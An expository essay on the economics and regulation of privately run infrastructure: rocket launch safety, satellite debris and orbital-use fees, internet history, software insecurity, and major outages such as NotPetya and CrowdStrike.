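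Other parts of the response were weaker. An FAA panel began reviewing the danger in February 2025 and had identified high risks to aircraft by May. The agency suspended the panel in August, saying it was already carrying out most of the recommendations. In January 2026 it issued its first safety alert to airlines about rocket debris, telling them to carry enough fuel for a delay. Until May 2025 Musk had also been advising the president on cutting regulation, and ProPublica reported that staff in the FAA office that licenses his rockets were nervous about it. That makes it hard to regard the regulator as fully independent.

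SpaceX also investigates its own failures, under FAA supervision. After a booster failed in May 2026, the FAA required an investigation led by the company, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026). The FAA closed the investigation on 13 July. By contrast, independent investigators examine airliner crashes and publish their findings.

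Starship is improving. On 14 November 2026 SpaceX caught the upper stage at its launch tower for the first time, but lost the booster. However, authorities had delayed flights to and from Hawaii the day before because of possible debris, according to *Обломки Starship задержали авиарейсы на западном побережье США* (2026), a Russian news report that mentions no damage or injuries.

### Rules for many more launches

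The White House wants American companies to be able to make 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030. The FAA has proposed eight rule changes since October 2026 to speed up licensing, and plans a larger overhaul in 2027. Some of the changes look harmless, such as accepting applications electronically. The three proposals from November affect safety more directly. AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* explains that two would change when a company must destroy an off-course rocket and when it can switch off the system for doing so. The third would let companies account for a spacecraft breaking up when they calculate whether its uncontrolled return could hurt several people at once. This would make their estimates more accurate if they can predict the break-up well, but it would not make the spacecraft safer.

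Comments on those three proposals are due by 9 December, according to *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), a law firm's summary. It reports that space organisations, associations and individuals generally supported the earlier proposals in their comments. None of the eight proposals would end the learning period or raise the limit on insurance.

The FAA's main limit on danger to the public applies to each flight separately. A launch may go ahead if the expected number of people it kills or seriously injures on the ground or at sea is no more than 0.0001. The agency expects to license 10,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2035. If each just met the limit, they would kill or seriously injure an average of one bystander a year. Most flights are safer than the limit requires, but the limit does not become stricter as the number of flights grows.

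## Satellites and orbital debris

Cheaper launches have allowed private firms to put many satellites in low orbit, the region up to 2,000 kilometres above the ground. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) counted 44,964 tracked objects around the Earth at the end of 2025. Of these, 16,946 were working or dead satellites, and the rest were old rocket stages, fragments and unidentified objects. Any of them can hit a satellite, and a bad collision makes thousands more fragments. Most of the argument is about a disaster that hasn't happened, since two intact satellites have collided by accident only once, in 2009, and nobody was hurt.

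### What the constellations provide

SpaceX's Starlink, which provides internet access, is by far the largest constellation, a group of satellites that work as one system. At the end of September 2026, it had 13.6 million subscribers, about 11,100 satellites and coverage in 174 countries or markets, according to Keith (2026), in *Starlink Reaches 13.6 Million Subscribers Globally as SpaceX Revenue Jumps 161%*. In July, its nearest rivals were OneWeb with 654 satellites, Amazon with 394, and the Chinese networks Qianfan with 238 and Guowang with 186, according to AzerNEWS's *Starlink satellite fleet reaches 11,000 in orbit, Elon Musk says*.

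Starlink needs so many satellites because each one passes over a given place in a few minutes. Older internet satellites stay above one spot, which is possible only at an altitude of 36,000 kilometres, where a signal takes about half a second for the round trip. CircleID's *Starlink Update* quotes the company's figure of around 24 milliseconds for the delay on Starlink. Customers now pay for the service at a rate of about $21 billion a year, so it must be worth at least that much to them.

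Constellations are also useful when networks on the ground fail. Emergency workers relied on Starlink after Hurricane Helene cut off western North Carolina in 2024. SpaceX sent terminals to Ukraine within days of the Russian invasion in 2022, and the Ukrainian army came to depend on them. This gave SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, an unusual say in the war, and that year he refused to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Other companies sell satellite images, including Planet Labs, which photographs nearly all of the Earth's land every day for farmers, insurers, journalists and other customers.

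### How one satellite endangers the rest

Satellites in low orbit cross one another's paths in every direction, typically at about 10 kilometres a second relative to each other. At that speed, a one-kilogram fragment carries as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, estimate how often objects would collide by treating them like molecules in a gas. In a thin shell of space around the Earth, the expected number of collisions per second is

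½ × *n*² × *A* × *v* × *V*

where *n* is the number of satellites per cubic kilometre, *A* is the area within which two of them would hit, *v* is their relative speed and *V* is the volume of the shell. Because *n* is squared, doubling the number of satellites doubles the risk to each one and quadruples the total number of collisions.

Collision risk in orbit is a commons problem. Suppose *N* identical satellites share an orbital shell and can't steer. If each has a yearly chance *kN* of being in a collision, the group loses *kN*² satellites a year. Adding one more satellite raises the yearly losses by about 2*kN*. Half of that increase is the risk to the new satellite, which its owner will take into account, and the other half falls on the satellites already there.

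A company with a single satellite has a reason to consider only half of the immediate damage from a collision with another company's satellite. It has even less reason to consider the fragments, which may stay in orbit long after the company has closed and will mostly threaten other people's property. Nobody charges it for either kind of harm to others. If it doesn't launch, a competitor can take its place in orbit and the profit.

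### When a cascade sustains itself

In 1978 the NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais warned that fragments from one collision could cause further collisions, until debris multiplied faster than it fell back to Earth. Much as in a nuclear chain reaction, this happens if each collision leads on average to more than one other. That average is the number of fragments large enough to destroy a satellite, multiplied by the yearly chance that each fragment does so and by the number of years the fragments stay in orbit.

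Altitude matters because traces of air slow objects in low orbit and eventually bring them down. Fragments last a few years at 500 kilometres, but often more than a century at 800. Suppose a collision produces 1,000 dangerous fragments, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of destroying another object. If they stay up for five years, they cause an average of 0.05 further collisions and the cascade dies out, but over 150 years they cause 1.5 and the cascade grows.

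There is fairly good evidence that the higher orbits are already past this point. Thiele and colleagues cite simulations in which orbits above 600 to 800 kilometres are unstable, and ESA expects debris in low orbit to keep growing even without further launches. More surprisingly, Hugh Lewis and Kessler calculated in 2025 that the main Starlink shell, at about 550 kilometres, is also past the threshold because it holds so many large satellites.

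Whether that calculation describes the real danger at 550 kilometres depends on how well satellites avoid collisions, how often they fail, and how quickly the failed ones come down. ESA assumes in its projections that constellation satellites with engines avoid every collision while they are working. Avoidance lowers the chance that a fragment hits anything, but dead satellites can't manoeuvre. The word "runaway" is also misleading, because the process would take decades or centuries. ESA projects that after 200 years of present behaviour, the overall risk in low orbit would be four times its benchmark for sustainability, which is the risk that results from launching at the 2014 rate and removing 90% of satellites on time.

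### The CRASH Clock

Thiele and colleagues propose the CRASH Clock to measure how much satellite operators now depend on manoeuvres to avoid collisions. It is the expected time, if all manoeuvring stopped, until two tracked objects in low orbit pass close enough that they might collide. The table combines their latest figures with earlier ones from the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page, and adds the chance of at least one such approach within a day.

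| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| January 2020 | 102 days | 1% |
| January 2022 | 26 days | 4% |
| January 2024 | 6.8 days | 14% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

The number of days depends heavily on what counts as a possible collision. The table counts any pass in which the centres of two satellites come within 10 metres of each other, because a Starlink satellite can be about 30 metres long and might be pointing in any direction, though two satellites could pass at that distance without touching. With a distance of 4.8 metres, based on the average size of constellation satellites, the figure for June 2025 rises from 5.5 days to 23. The first version of the paper gave 2.8 days for that month, as Gizmodo's *New ‘CRASH Clock’ Warns of 2.8-Day Window Before Likely Orbital Collision* reported, and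 the researchers nearly doubled it after receiving comments.

The clock's trend is much more reliable than its level, because the time shrank by a factor of 30 between 2018 and June 2025 under either distance. If the same proportion still holds, the more cautious version of the clock stood at about ten days in May 2026.

Another fair objection is that the formula scatters satellites at random, while constellation satellites fly in coordinated patterns and would take time to drift out of them. The researchers checked this by simulating the real orbits, and the results agreed with the formula to within a factor of two. But their simulation counted approaches within 100 metres rather than collisions, and left out air drag. The clock also ignores debris too small to track, which would make it understate the risk rather than overstate it.

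The clock does not measure the likelihood that manoeuvring will stop. The most plausible cause is a solar storm, which heats and expands the upper atmosphere and drags satellites off their predicted paths. During a storm in May 2024, nearly half of the working satellites in low orbit manoeuvred within three days, which made it very hard to predict close approaches. No collision followed, but the storm of 1859 was at least twice as intense. Thiele and colleagues compare the short-term effect of a major collision to that of a large oil spill. Satellites would continue to work, but at a higher risk.

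### Government debris and private traffic

Governments created much of the worst debris. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile at about 850 kilometres, producing more than 3,000 trackable fragments, many of which are still in orbit. Russia did the same at a lower altitude in 2021, and most of those fragments have since fallen out of orbit. The United States and India have also destroyed satellites in tests.

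Abandoned hardware is a larger long-term problem than weapons tests. ESA scored intact objects in low orbit by their chance of breaking up in a collision and the damage this would do. Old rocket stages accounted for 65% of the total, dead satellites for 30% and constellations for only 3%. Many of the most dangerous stages are Soviet and orbit near 850 kilometres. The figure for constellations is somewhat optimistic, because ESA assumed that operators successfully dispose of 90% of their satellites.

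In 2009, a dead Russian military satellite hit Iridium 33, a working communications satellite owned by an American company, at an altitude of about 780 kilometres. Iridium 33 could have moved out of the way, but nobody had identified the approach as dangerous. Responsibility was also mixed in August 2024, when the upper stage of a state-built Chinese rocket broke up at about 800 kilometres after delivering the first Qianfan satellites.

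Private operators, however, create most of the present traffic. Starlink satellites made 148,696 avoidance manoeuvres between June and November 2025, or one every 1.8 minutes, some of them to avoid government debris. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024) describes how a satellite that moves to avoid a collision can come too close to its neighbours, which then have to move as well. In one case, a single fragment from the Russian test led to 27 further manoeuvres within the fleet. But in the CRASH Clock calculation, possible collisions between two satellites have outnumbered those between satellites and debris since about 2020, because so many satellites have been launched.

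### What self-interest achieves

A company with thousands of satellites, unlike a company with one, is likely to hit its own property. In the simple model above, an operator that owns a share *s* of the satellites bears (1 + *s*)/2 of the immediate loss from adding another. SpaceX owns about 70% of working satellites, according to BGR's *SpaceX Just Hit An Important Milestone After Launching More Starlink Satellites*, so it would bear about 85% of the loss. In the shells that Starlink has almost to itself, SpaceX would bear nearly all of the loss.

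SpaceX has behaved roughly as this predicts. By 2023 its satellites moved to avoid a collision whenever the chance of one exceeded 1 in 100,000, a tenth of operators' usual threshold, and the company has since become more cautious. It has brought down about 1,660 satellites. In January 2026 it announced plans to lower about 4,400 satellites from 550 to 480 kilometres, where a failed satellite falls much sooner. ESA attributes part of the recent improvement in disposal to constellations, because they use low orbits and retire their satellites.

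This self-interest weakens outside the company's own orbits and beyond the life of its satellites. A Starlink satellite works for about five years, so SpaceX gains little from preventing a collision that might happen in 2080. SpaceX could even benefit from damage to a rival. Some operators have chosen higher orbits, which are worse for everyone else. OneWeb's satellites orbit at about 1,200 kilometres, where a failed one will stay for centuries unless someone removes it.

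Avoiding collisions also works only if operators tell each other where their satellites are going. In 2019 ESA had to move one of its satellites out of the way of a Starlink satellite because a fault in SpaceX's alert system had hidden the rising risk. In December 2025 a Chinese spacecraft passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite. Competitors, and especially rival governments, have reasons to keep their plans secret, and no single company can fix that by being careful.

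### A fee for using orbit

The standard economic remedy is to charge each operator for the risk it imposes on others. In *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry*, Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020) estimated how large the charge should be. They combined a model of satellites and debris with a model of companies' decisions to launch, and fitted both to historical data. They then compared two futures. In one, companies launch whenever another satellite is profitable for them. In the other, they also pay a yearly fee for each satellite equal to the cost it imposes on everyone else, including the future cost of its debris.

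The best fee started at $14,900 per satellite in 2020 and rose by about 14% a year to $235,000 in 2040. These fees equal between 0.7% and 11% of the average satellite's annual profit in 2015. The fee raised the industry's long-run value from about $600 billion to about $3 trillion. When the researchers varied the physical parameters, the value in 2040 rose by a factor of 4.2 to 6.5 in 95% of cases. Operators gain as a group despite paying the fee, because they lose fewer satellites and waste less money on excess launches.

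Cleaning up debris achieved far less in the same model. Removing half of all debris every year for free recovered at most 9.5% of the lost value, and in some cases made matters slightly worse. Companies willing to accept a 0.1% yearly risk of losing a satellite respond to safer orbits by launching more, until the risk is back at 0.1%.

Both results assume open access, meaning that anyone can launch and that companies keep launching until collision risk eliminates the profit from one more satellite. This assumption fit the industry better in 2015 than it does now, when one company owns most of the satellites and already bears much of the risk it creates. The gain from a fee is therefore probably smaller now. The study also counts value to satellite owners but not to their customers, who would lose something if fewer satellites made service worse or more expensive.

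Other assumptions make the estimate too low. Rao and colleagues left out collisions between pieces of debris, so a runaway cascade can't happen in their model. They also assumed that half the debris falls out of orbit each year, which is far too high a rate at 800 kilometres. They describe their figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude, which seems right.

On the path they projected, the fee for 2026 would be roughly $35,000 per satellite, or about $400 million a year for Starlink. Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth* puts the operating profit of SpaceX's connectivity business, before depreciation and some other costs, at $3.5 billion in the third quarter alone. A flat fee of this size would hardly affect how many satellites SpaceX launches. A fee that varied with risk, low for a satellite at 480 kilometres and high for a heavy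 one at 1,200, could do more good.

No country charges an orbital-use fee yet. Every country would need to charge the same rate, or operators would register wherever the fee was lowest, but each country could keep its own revenue. A group of Pacific island countries already manages tuna fishing this way, leasing fishing rights at a common minimum price.

### Disposal rules

Governments rely on disposal rules instead. Since 2002 the main space agencies have recommended that satellites and rocket stages leave low orbit within 25 years of finishing their work, but the guideline isn't binding. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites because they use radio frequencies, adopted a five-year limit in 2022. The European Space Agency (ESA) did the same for its own missions in 2023.

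Compliance is improving, mostly because of where companies put their satellites. Of the satellites under 1,000 kilograms that have finished their missions in low orbit since 2020, between 86% and 99% were low enough to come down within the 25-year limit without any action. Only 57% of heavier satellites will come down in time. ESA thinks the usual target of 90% successful disposal is too low to stop the amount of debris from growing, and that the rate must get close to 100%. Public agencies also have trouble complying. According to ESA's *SDM compliance evolution*, only 57% of the missions ESA contributes to showed a high level of alignment in debris reviews up to January 2026.

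Penalties have been very small. In 2023, the FCC issued its first fine for space debris to the television company Dish, which paid $150,000 after an old satellite ran short of fuel and was left well below the disposal orbit Dish had promised. A larger company would earn more than that by operating a satellite for a few extra weeks.

Lawsuits over debris damage are hard to win. Under a 1972 treaty, the country that launched a satellite is liable for damage it does in orbit, but only if that country or its operator was at fault. The victim must also show whose debris caused the damage, which is usually impossible for a fragment a centimetre wide because it is too small to track.

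### Plans for a million satellites

SpaceX has asked to expand Starlink to 42,000 satellites and, separately, to launch up to one million satellites to serve as AI data centres, according to BGR. Chinese organisations filed plans for about 200,000 satellites in December 2025. Many of these satellites will probably never be launched. The international system for allocating radio frequencies favours whoever files first, so companies and governments have a reason to request more than they intend to build.

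A million satellites would be about 90 times as many as Starlink has now. If they occupied ten times as much space, each would have nine times as many close approaches as a Starlink satellite has today, and the total number of close approaches would be about 800 times Starlink's. Software might be able to handle that many. Failed satellites would be harder to manage, because even if 99% of the satellites left orbit, 10,000 dead ones would remain, nearly as many as Starlink's working fleet.

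Prompt disposal also has drawbacks. About 1,200 intact objects re-entered the atmosphere in 2025. Most of each satellite burns up, leaving metal particles at high altitude whose effects scientists are still trying to measure. Some pieces reach the ground, and although the risk to any one person is extremely low, ESA expects total casualties to grow with the number of re-entries unless designs become safer. A million satellites would also greatly harm astronomy, and Robert Massey of the Royal Astronomical Society believes they would ruin the night sky for everyone on Earth, BGR reports.

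## Internet infrastructure

Most of the world's internet traffic passes through buried and undersea cables, routers and data centres, nearly all of which belong to private companies. The US government paid for much of the early network and handed its backbone to private carriers in 1995. About 6 billion people now use the internet, according to the International Telecommunication Union. But a fault or an attack at one company can stop work at ports, airlines and hospitals in many countries within hours, and the makers of faulty software usually pay little of the cost.

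### From a public backbone to private carriers

Researchers in the United States and Britain worked out the basic ideas of the internet in the 1960s. ARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the first contracts and test networks (Vermeer, 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*). TCP/IP, the shared set of rules that lets networks of different designs exchange data, dates from 1974.

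In 1986 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American research, linked six computing centres with a network called NSFNET. Traffic overloaded it within a year. The NSF then paid for a much faster backbone, which Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, built with the computer maker IBM and the telephone company MCI. The project's final report, *NSFNET*, puts the federal contribution at $57.9 million over seven and a half years, with another $5 million from the state of Michigan. The backbone connected 217 networks in July 1988 and more than 50,000 by April 1995.

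IBM and MCI both had commercial reasons for giving far more staff time and equipment than their agreements required. IBM's large computers worked badly with the TCP/IP networks that most campuses used, and MCI wanted to learn about carrying data before its rivals did. They also brought the habits of companies with paying customers. For example, if MCI's engineers couldn't repair a line within a few hours, the problem was supposed to go to a vice-president.

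The NSF restricted its backbone to traffic that supported research and education. Businesses that wanted to exchange commercial traffic therefore needed private networks, and several companies built them. In 1994 the NSF chose Sprint, MFS Datanet and Bellcore to run exchange points where these networks could connect, according to Merit's *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019). The NSF shut down its backbone on 30 April 1995, by which time regional networks could buy the same service from private carriers.

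Kende (2015), in *Happy Birthday, Backbone*, compares the 16 million internet users of 1995 with more than 3 billion twenty years later. He adds that nobody can know what would have happened if the government had kept its backbone. The first popular web browsers had just appeared, so commercial traffic would probably have grown rapidly anyway. Vermeer thinks the early internet might be a best case for partnership between government and industry. The state paid while the technology was risky, acted as an early customer, and left once competing firms could take over. The internet was also less hazardous than nuclear power, because a network failure in 1995 would have delayed some email, while a reactor failure could have forced a city to evacuate.

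Despite competition, private carriers were imprudent in the late 1990s, borrowing heavily to lay far more optical fibre than anyone needed. WorldCom, which had bought MCI and one of the largest backbones, committed an $11 billion accounting fraud and went bankrupt in 2002. Its investors lost nearly everything, but its network kept running, and the surplus fibre made capacity cheap for later companies. Private carriers have served people in remote places less well, because a cable there costs more than customers will pay. In 2021 Congress set aside $42 billion to connect these places.

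### Names, addresses and standards

Two networks can't use the same address, so somebody has to keep the master lists. For years one computer scientist, Jon Postel, did most of this work under government contracts. In 1998 the US government gave the job to a new non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). The government kept a supervisory role until October 2016.

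A private company, Network Solutions, held a monopoly on registering names ending in .com and charged $50 a year for each. In 1999, ICANN began letting other companies sell them, and the price soon fell to around $10. But Network Solutions' successor, Verisign, still has the exclusive right to run the underlying .com list. It charged sellers $10.26 a name in 2025 and keeps about two-thirds of its revenue as operating profit. The list is extremely reliable, but customers pay a monopoly price for it.

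Volunteer engineers, many employed by technology companies, write the internet's technical standards through the Internet Engineering Task Force. The group once refused a US government request to make lawful wiretapping easier. Vermeer cites the refusal as a drawback of private control, which limits a government's ability to protect its interests. The engineers argued that the change would harm security, and a later breach supports their argument. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies and copied information related to court-ordered surveillance.

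### What free services are worth

Most people pay nothing for web search or email, so national income accounts show little of their value. *How much is social media worth?* explains that economists measure a customer's benefit by consumer surplus, the difference between the most someone would pay for a service and its price. When a service is free, all its value to the user is surplus, but economists have no sales from which to estimate it.

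Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, estimated the value of online services to their users by offering people money to stop using them. Each participant chose between keeping a service and giving it up for a set period in return for a sum that the researchers varied at random. If 30% of people accept $10 and 70% accept $100, the median value lies between the two, and a curve fitted to many such answers gives an estimate of it. In one experiment on Facebook, the researchers made the offer real for a few randomly chosen participants, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

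According to MIT Sloan, the median American user would need to be paid $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 to go without email and $3,648 to go without digital maps. These choices were hypothetical. It would be hard to check that someone had avoided every search engine for a year, and few participants can have known what a year without them would be like.

The three figures add up to $29,592, which was close to the median American adult's annual income at the time and more than most people could pay. The answers show what people would demand to give up something they already have, which is often much more than they would spend on it. Adding the figures up is also questionable, because each answer assumes that the person keeps everything else, so someone without email could still send text messages.

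A median also doesn't show how much users differ. In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked Americans about giving up AI chatbots for a month, and the median valuation was $11.40 but the mean was $124.50. The funding of this research also matters. Stanford GSB reports that a later experiment comparing ten online services was a partnership with Meta, which owns three of them.

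A larger problem is that the method asks one person to leave while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this on college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. In their 2023 working paper, TikTok users wanted an average of $59 to leave for four weeks while others remained, but would pay $28 to have everyone leave, including themselves. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. Many students seem to use these platforms mainly because being the only one absent is unpleasant, yet the standard method would count them as beneficiaries. This criticism applies much less to search and maps, since using a map does little harm to people who don't.

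The benefits would exceed reported losses from internet crime even if the three services were worth only 1% of the survey figures, or about $300 a year to each of 250 million American adults. That totals $74 billion a year, more than four times the $16.6 billion in losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2024. Many victims don't report their losses, but the survey figures would probably have to be too high by much more than a factor of 100 for losses to match the benefits.

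Companies collect only a small part of the benefit. Google's parent company had about $52 billion in US revenue in 2017, or roughly $210 per adult. That is 1.2% of the value that survey respondents placed on search alone, close to Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in general capture 2% of the value of their innovations. Taxpayers also deserve some of the credit, since the NSF helped fund the Stanford project in which Google's founders developed their search method.

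### Why software is insecure

The market that produced these services has been much worse at protecting them. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) argues that the main cause is incentives, using cash machines as an example. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless, which led to widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they chose measures that worked.

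Software buyers usually can't tell which products are secure. Anderson borrows George Akerlof's example of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are good. Buyers offer the average, $2,000, so owners of good cars refuse to sell. Once buyers notice that only bad cars are left, the price falls to $1,000. A company that spends heavily on secure code is in the same position as the owner of a good car, because customers won't pay extra for a quality they can't see.

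Speed matters more than security to software companies because a program becomes more useful as more people use it. Users then find it expensive to switch, so the first successful product can hold the market for years. Anderson describes the resulting policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and considers it perfectly rational. A new platform must also attract outside programmers, who find strict security rules a nuisance.

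Much of the damage from insecure computers falls on people other than their owners. Criminals can take over thousands of home computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. The economist Hal Varian observed that a person might spend $100 to protect their computer from attack, but would hardly spend $1 to stop it being used against Amazon. Software licences also leave customers to bear their own losses, typically by limiting the maker's liability to the price of the product. Buyers can rarely negotiate these terms.

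Independent testing might help buyers, depending on who hires the tester. Under an early American scheme, the government evaluated products it intended to use. A later international scheme, the Common Criteria, let the manufacturer choose and pay a commercial evaluator. Anderson argues that this encouraged manufacturers to look for the easiest evaluator, and says the scheme failed in all of the half-dozen or so disputes he took part in. Boeing's employees had a similar conflict of interest when they certified their own company's aircraft.

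Anderson uses arithmetic to illustrate another advantage that attackers have. Suppose a program has a million bugs, and a tester needs an average of a billion hours to find any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which doesn't follow from his assumptions. The correct figures make his point stronger.) A company can therefore work hard at security and still be breached by an amateur, which makes it difficult for a court to judge whether the company was careless.

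Not everyone accepts that the market has failed. A Mercatus Center paper argues that many writers on cybersecurity assert a market failure without explaining it. Firms sometimes respond to customers. In early 2002, after several destructive worms angered business users, Microsoft paused work on Windows for about two months to train programmers and look for flaws. But Windows already dominated the market by then, as one would expect from Anderson's argument.

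### What a breach costs the company

In a 2016 study, Sasha Romanosky examined about 12,000 cyber incidents. The typical incident cost the firm less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its annual revenue. He concluded that firms may have little financial reason to spend more on security. For example, a company with revenue of $50 million and a 10% chance of such an incident each year has an expected loss of only $20,000 a year. The average loss is much higher because a few incidents cost hundreds of times as much as the typical one, but a manager may never see one.

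Romanosky counted the costs to the firm but left out most losses to its customers and other people. In 2017 hackers stole records on about 147 million people from Equifax, a company that collects credit histories. Equifax had not installed a security fix that had been available for two months. Most of the victims had never chosen to deal with Equifax, so they couldn't take their business elsewhere. The company agreed to pay up to $700 million, or less than $5 per victim.

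Cyberattacks on hospitals can also kill patients. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated in 2023 that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, had led to the deaths of 42 to 67 hospital patients on Medicare between 2016 and 2021. Medicare is the American public insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, so the estimate excludes other patients.

### NotPetya

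On 27 June 2017, Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine through M.E.Doc, a tax program made by a small Ukrainian company and used by most businesses in the country. The hackers had taken control of the company's update server and used it to send customers a destructive program, later named NotPetya. It looked like ransomware, but nobody could unlock the files, even by paying.

NotPetya spread through company networks by collecting passwords from the memory of each infected computer and trying them on others. It also used EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed EternalBlue and reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. The NSA warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue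 a month later.

Sixteen years earlier, Anderson had described the NSA's temptation to keep software flaws secret. He imagined an American agency that finds a flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping quiet would let the agency spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. The agency would get credit for its own successful operations, while its superiors would probably never hear about foreign attacks that used the same flaw.

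The fix had been available for three months, so the victims bear some responsibility too. But one unprotected computer could be enough to let NotPetya into a network, where it used stolen passwords to spread to computers that had the fix. Disclosing the flaw earlier would therefore have slowed NotPetya but might not have stopped it.

The shipping company Maersk, which handles nearly a fifth of the world's container trade, had the tax program on a computer in Odesa. Within hours it lost almost its entire network, and lorries queued outside its ports. The attack destroyed every copy of the data that controlled access to the network except one in Ghana, where a power cut had already disconnected the machine. Staff rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days.

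Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the White House put the total damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. By his figures, the drug company Merck lost $870 million, FedEx $400 million and Maersk up to $300 million. The victims bore most of the loss themselves. Russia, the NSA and Microsoft paid nothing, and the maker of M.E.Doc was judgment-proof in Shavell's sense because it could not have paid even 1% of the damage.

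Insurers paid some of the losses after long disputes. Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies, and its insurers argued that the policies excluded acts of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck in 2022 and 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has told its members to exclude major state-backed attacks from cyber policies, so the attacks that could do the most damage are less likely than others to be covered by private insurance.

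### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. The software does this from the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 GMT on 19 July 2024, the company sent its Windows customers a small file describing new kinds of attack. The file required 21 pieces of information, but the software already on the computers supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it accessed memory it should not have, and Windows crashed.

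CrowdStrike's earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they didn't make the software check the last item. The company also sent such files to all its customers at once, although it released larger updates in stages. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed. Many couldn't stay running long enough to receive a fix, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

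The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage cost the largest 500 American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of this. Delta Air Lines put its loss at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract limited any liability to single-digit millions, or no more than 2% of Delta's claim. They also blamed Delta, whose competitors had recovered faster. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta proceed with claims including gross negligence, to which the contract's limit may not apply.

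CrowdStrike's shares fell by about a third in the weeks after the failure, cutting its market value by more than $25 billion. That was several times the estimated damage, although share prices in general also fell in early August. So investors initially expected a severe penalty, but the shares had recovered by early 2025 as it became clear that most customers were staying and that the contracts would probably be enforced. The company's direct costs over the next three reported quarters were less than $100 million.

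CrowdStrike was worth about $80 billion before the failure and could have paid for all the damage, but its contracts weakened its incentives as much as a lack of assets would have. It still had a commercial reason to avoid a second failure, and it now releases these files in stages and lets customers delay them. A staged release in July 2024 would have crashed a small number of computers, and the company could have stopped it there.

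### Concentration in the cloud

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell more than 60% of the world's cloud computing (the rental of computers in their data centres). All three employ better engineers than most of their customers could hire. But an outage at one of them can disrupt many unrelated businesses at once, as happened several times in late 2025.

On 20 October 2025, two automated programs at an Amazon data-centre hub in Virginia interfered with each other and erased the internet address of an important database. The failure spread to other Amazon services that depended on the database, and the disruption lasted about 15 hours. It affected banks, games, the messaging service Signal and the British tax authority. On 29 October, a faulty configuration change at Microsoft disrupted its cloud for more than eight hours. On 18 November, a file at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a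 fifth of all websites, grew too large for its software, and much of the company's network failed for about three hours. A configuration change at Cloudflare caused a shorter outage on 5 December.

All of these faults were accidents inside competent companies. The Cloudflare failure in November closely resembled CrowdStrike's, since both companies sent a defective file almost everywhere at once. Cloudflare, like CrowdStrike, promised afterwards to release such changes gradually. It could have learned this from CrowdStrike sixteen months earlier. Airlines have public investigators and a national system for reporting near misses, but the cloud industry relies on companies choosing to publish and read one another's accounts. (Cloudflare's were prompt and unusually frank.)

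Using a cloud provider may be a sensible choice for each business. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have 20 hours of downtime a year when they run their own computers, but only 5 when they share a cloud provider. Every business is better off, but their systems now fail at the same time. If one shop's payment system fails, its customers can go to the shop next door, unless that shop uses the same provider. No single business has much reason to pay for a second provider to reduce this shared risk. Cloud companies generally compensate customers for outages with credits worth part of a monthly bill, which don't reflect lost sales.

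### How private networks recover

The same companies also limit the effects of damage that the public rarely hears about. Ships' anchors, fishing gear and other hazards cause 150 to 200 faults in undersea cables every year. Most users notice nothing because operators lease or own capacity on several routes and the network redirects traffic automatically. This automatic rerouting comes from the network's publicly funded design of the 1960s and 1970s, but private companies paid for most of the cables.

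Anja Feldmann and colleagues found in 2020 that traffic on the European and American networks they studied rose by 15% to 20% within about a week as pandemic lockdowns began, an increase that would normally take several months. The networks handled it with few serious problems. Operators had built spare capacity for peak hours and quickly added more. Netflix and YouTube also reduced their video quality in Europe after a request from the European Commission.

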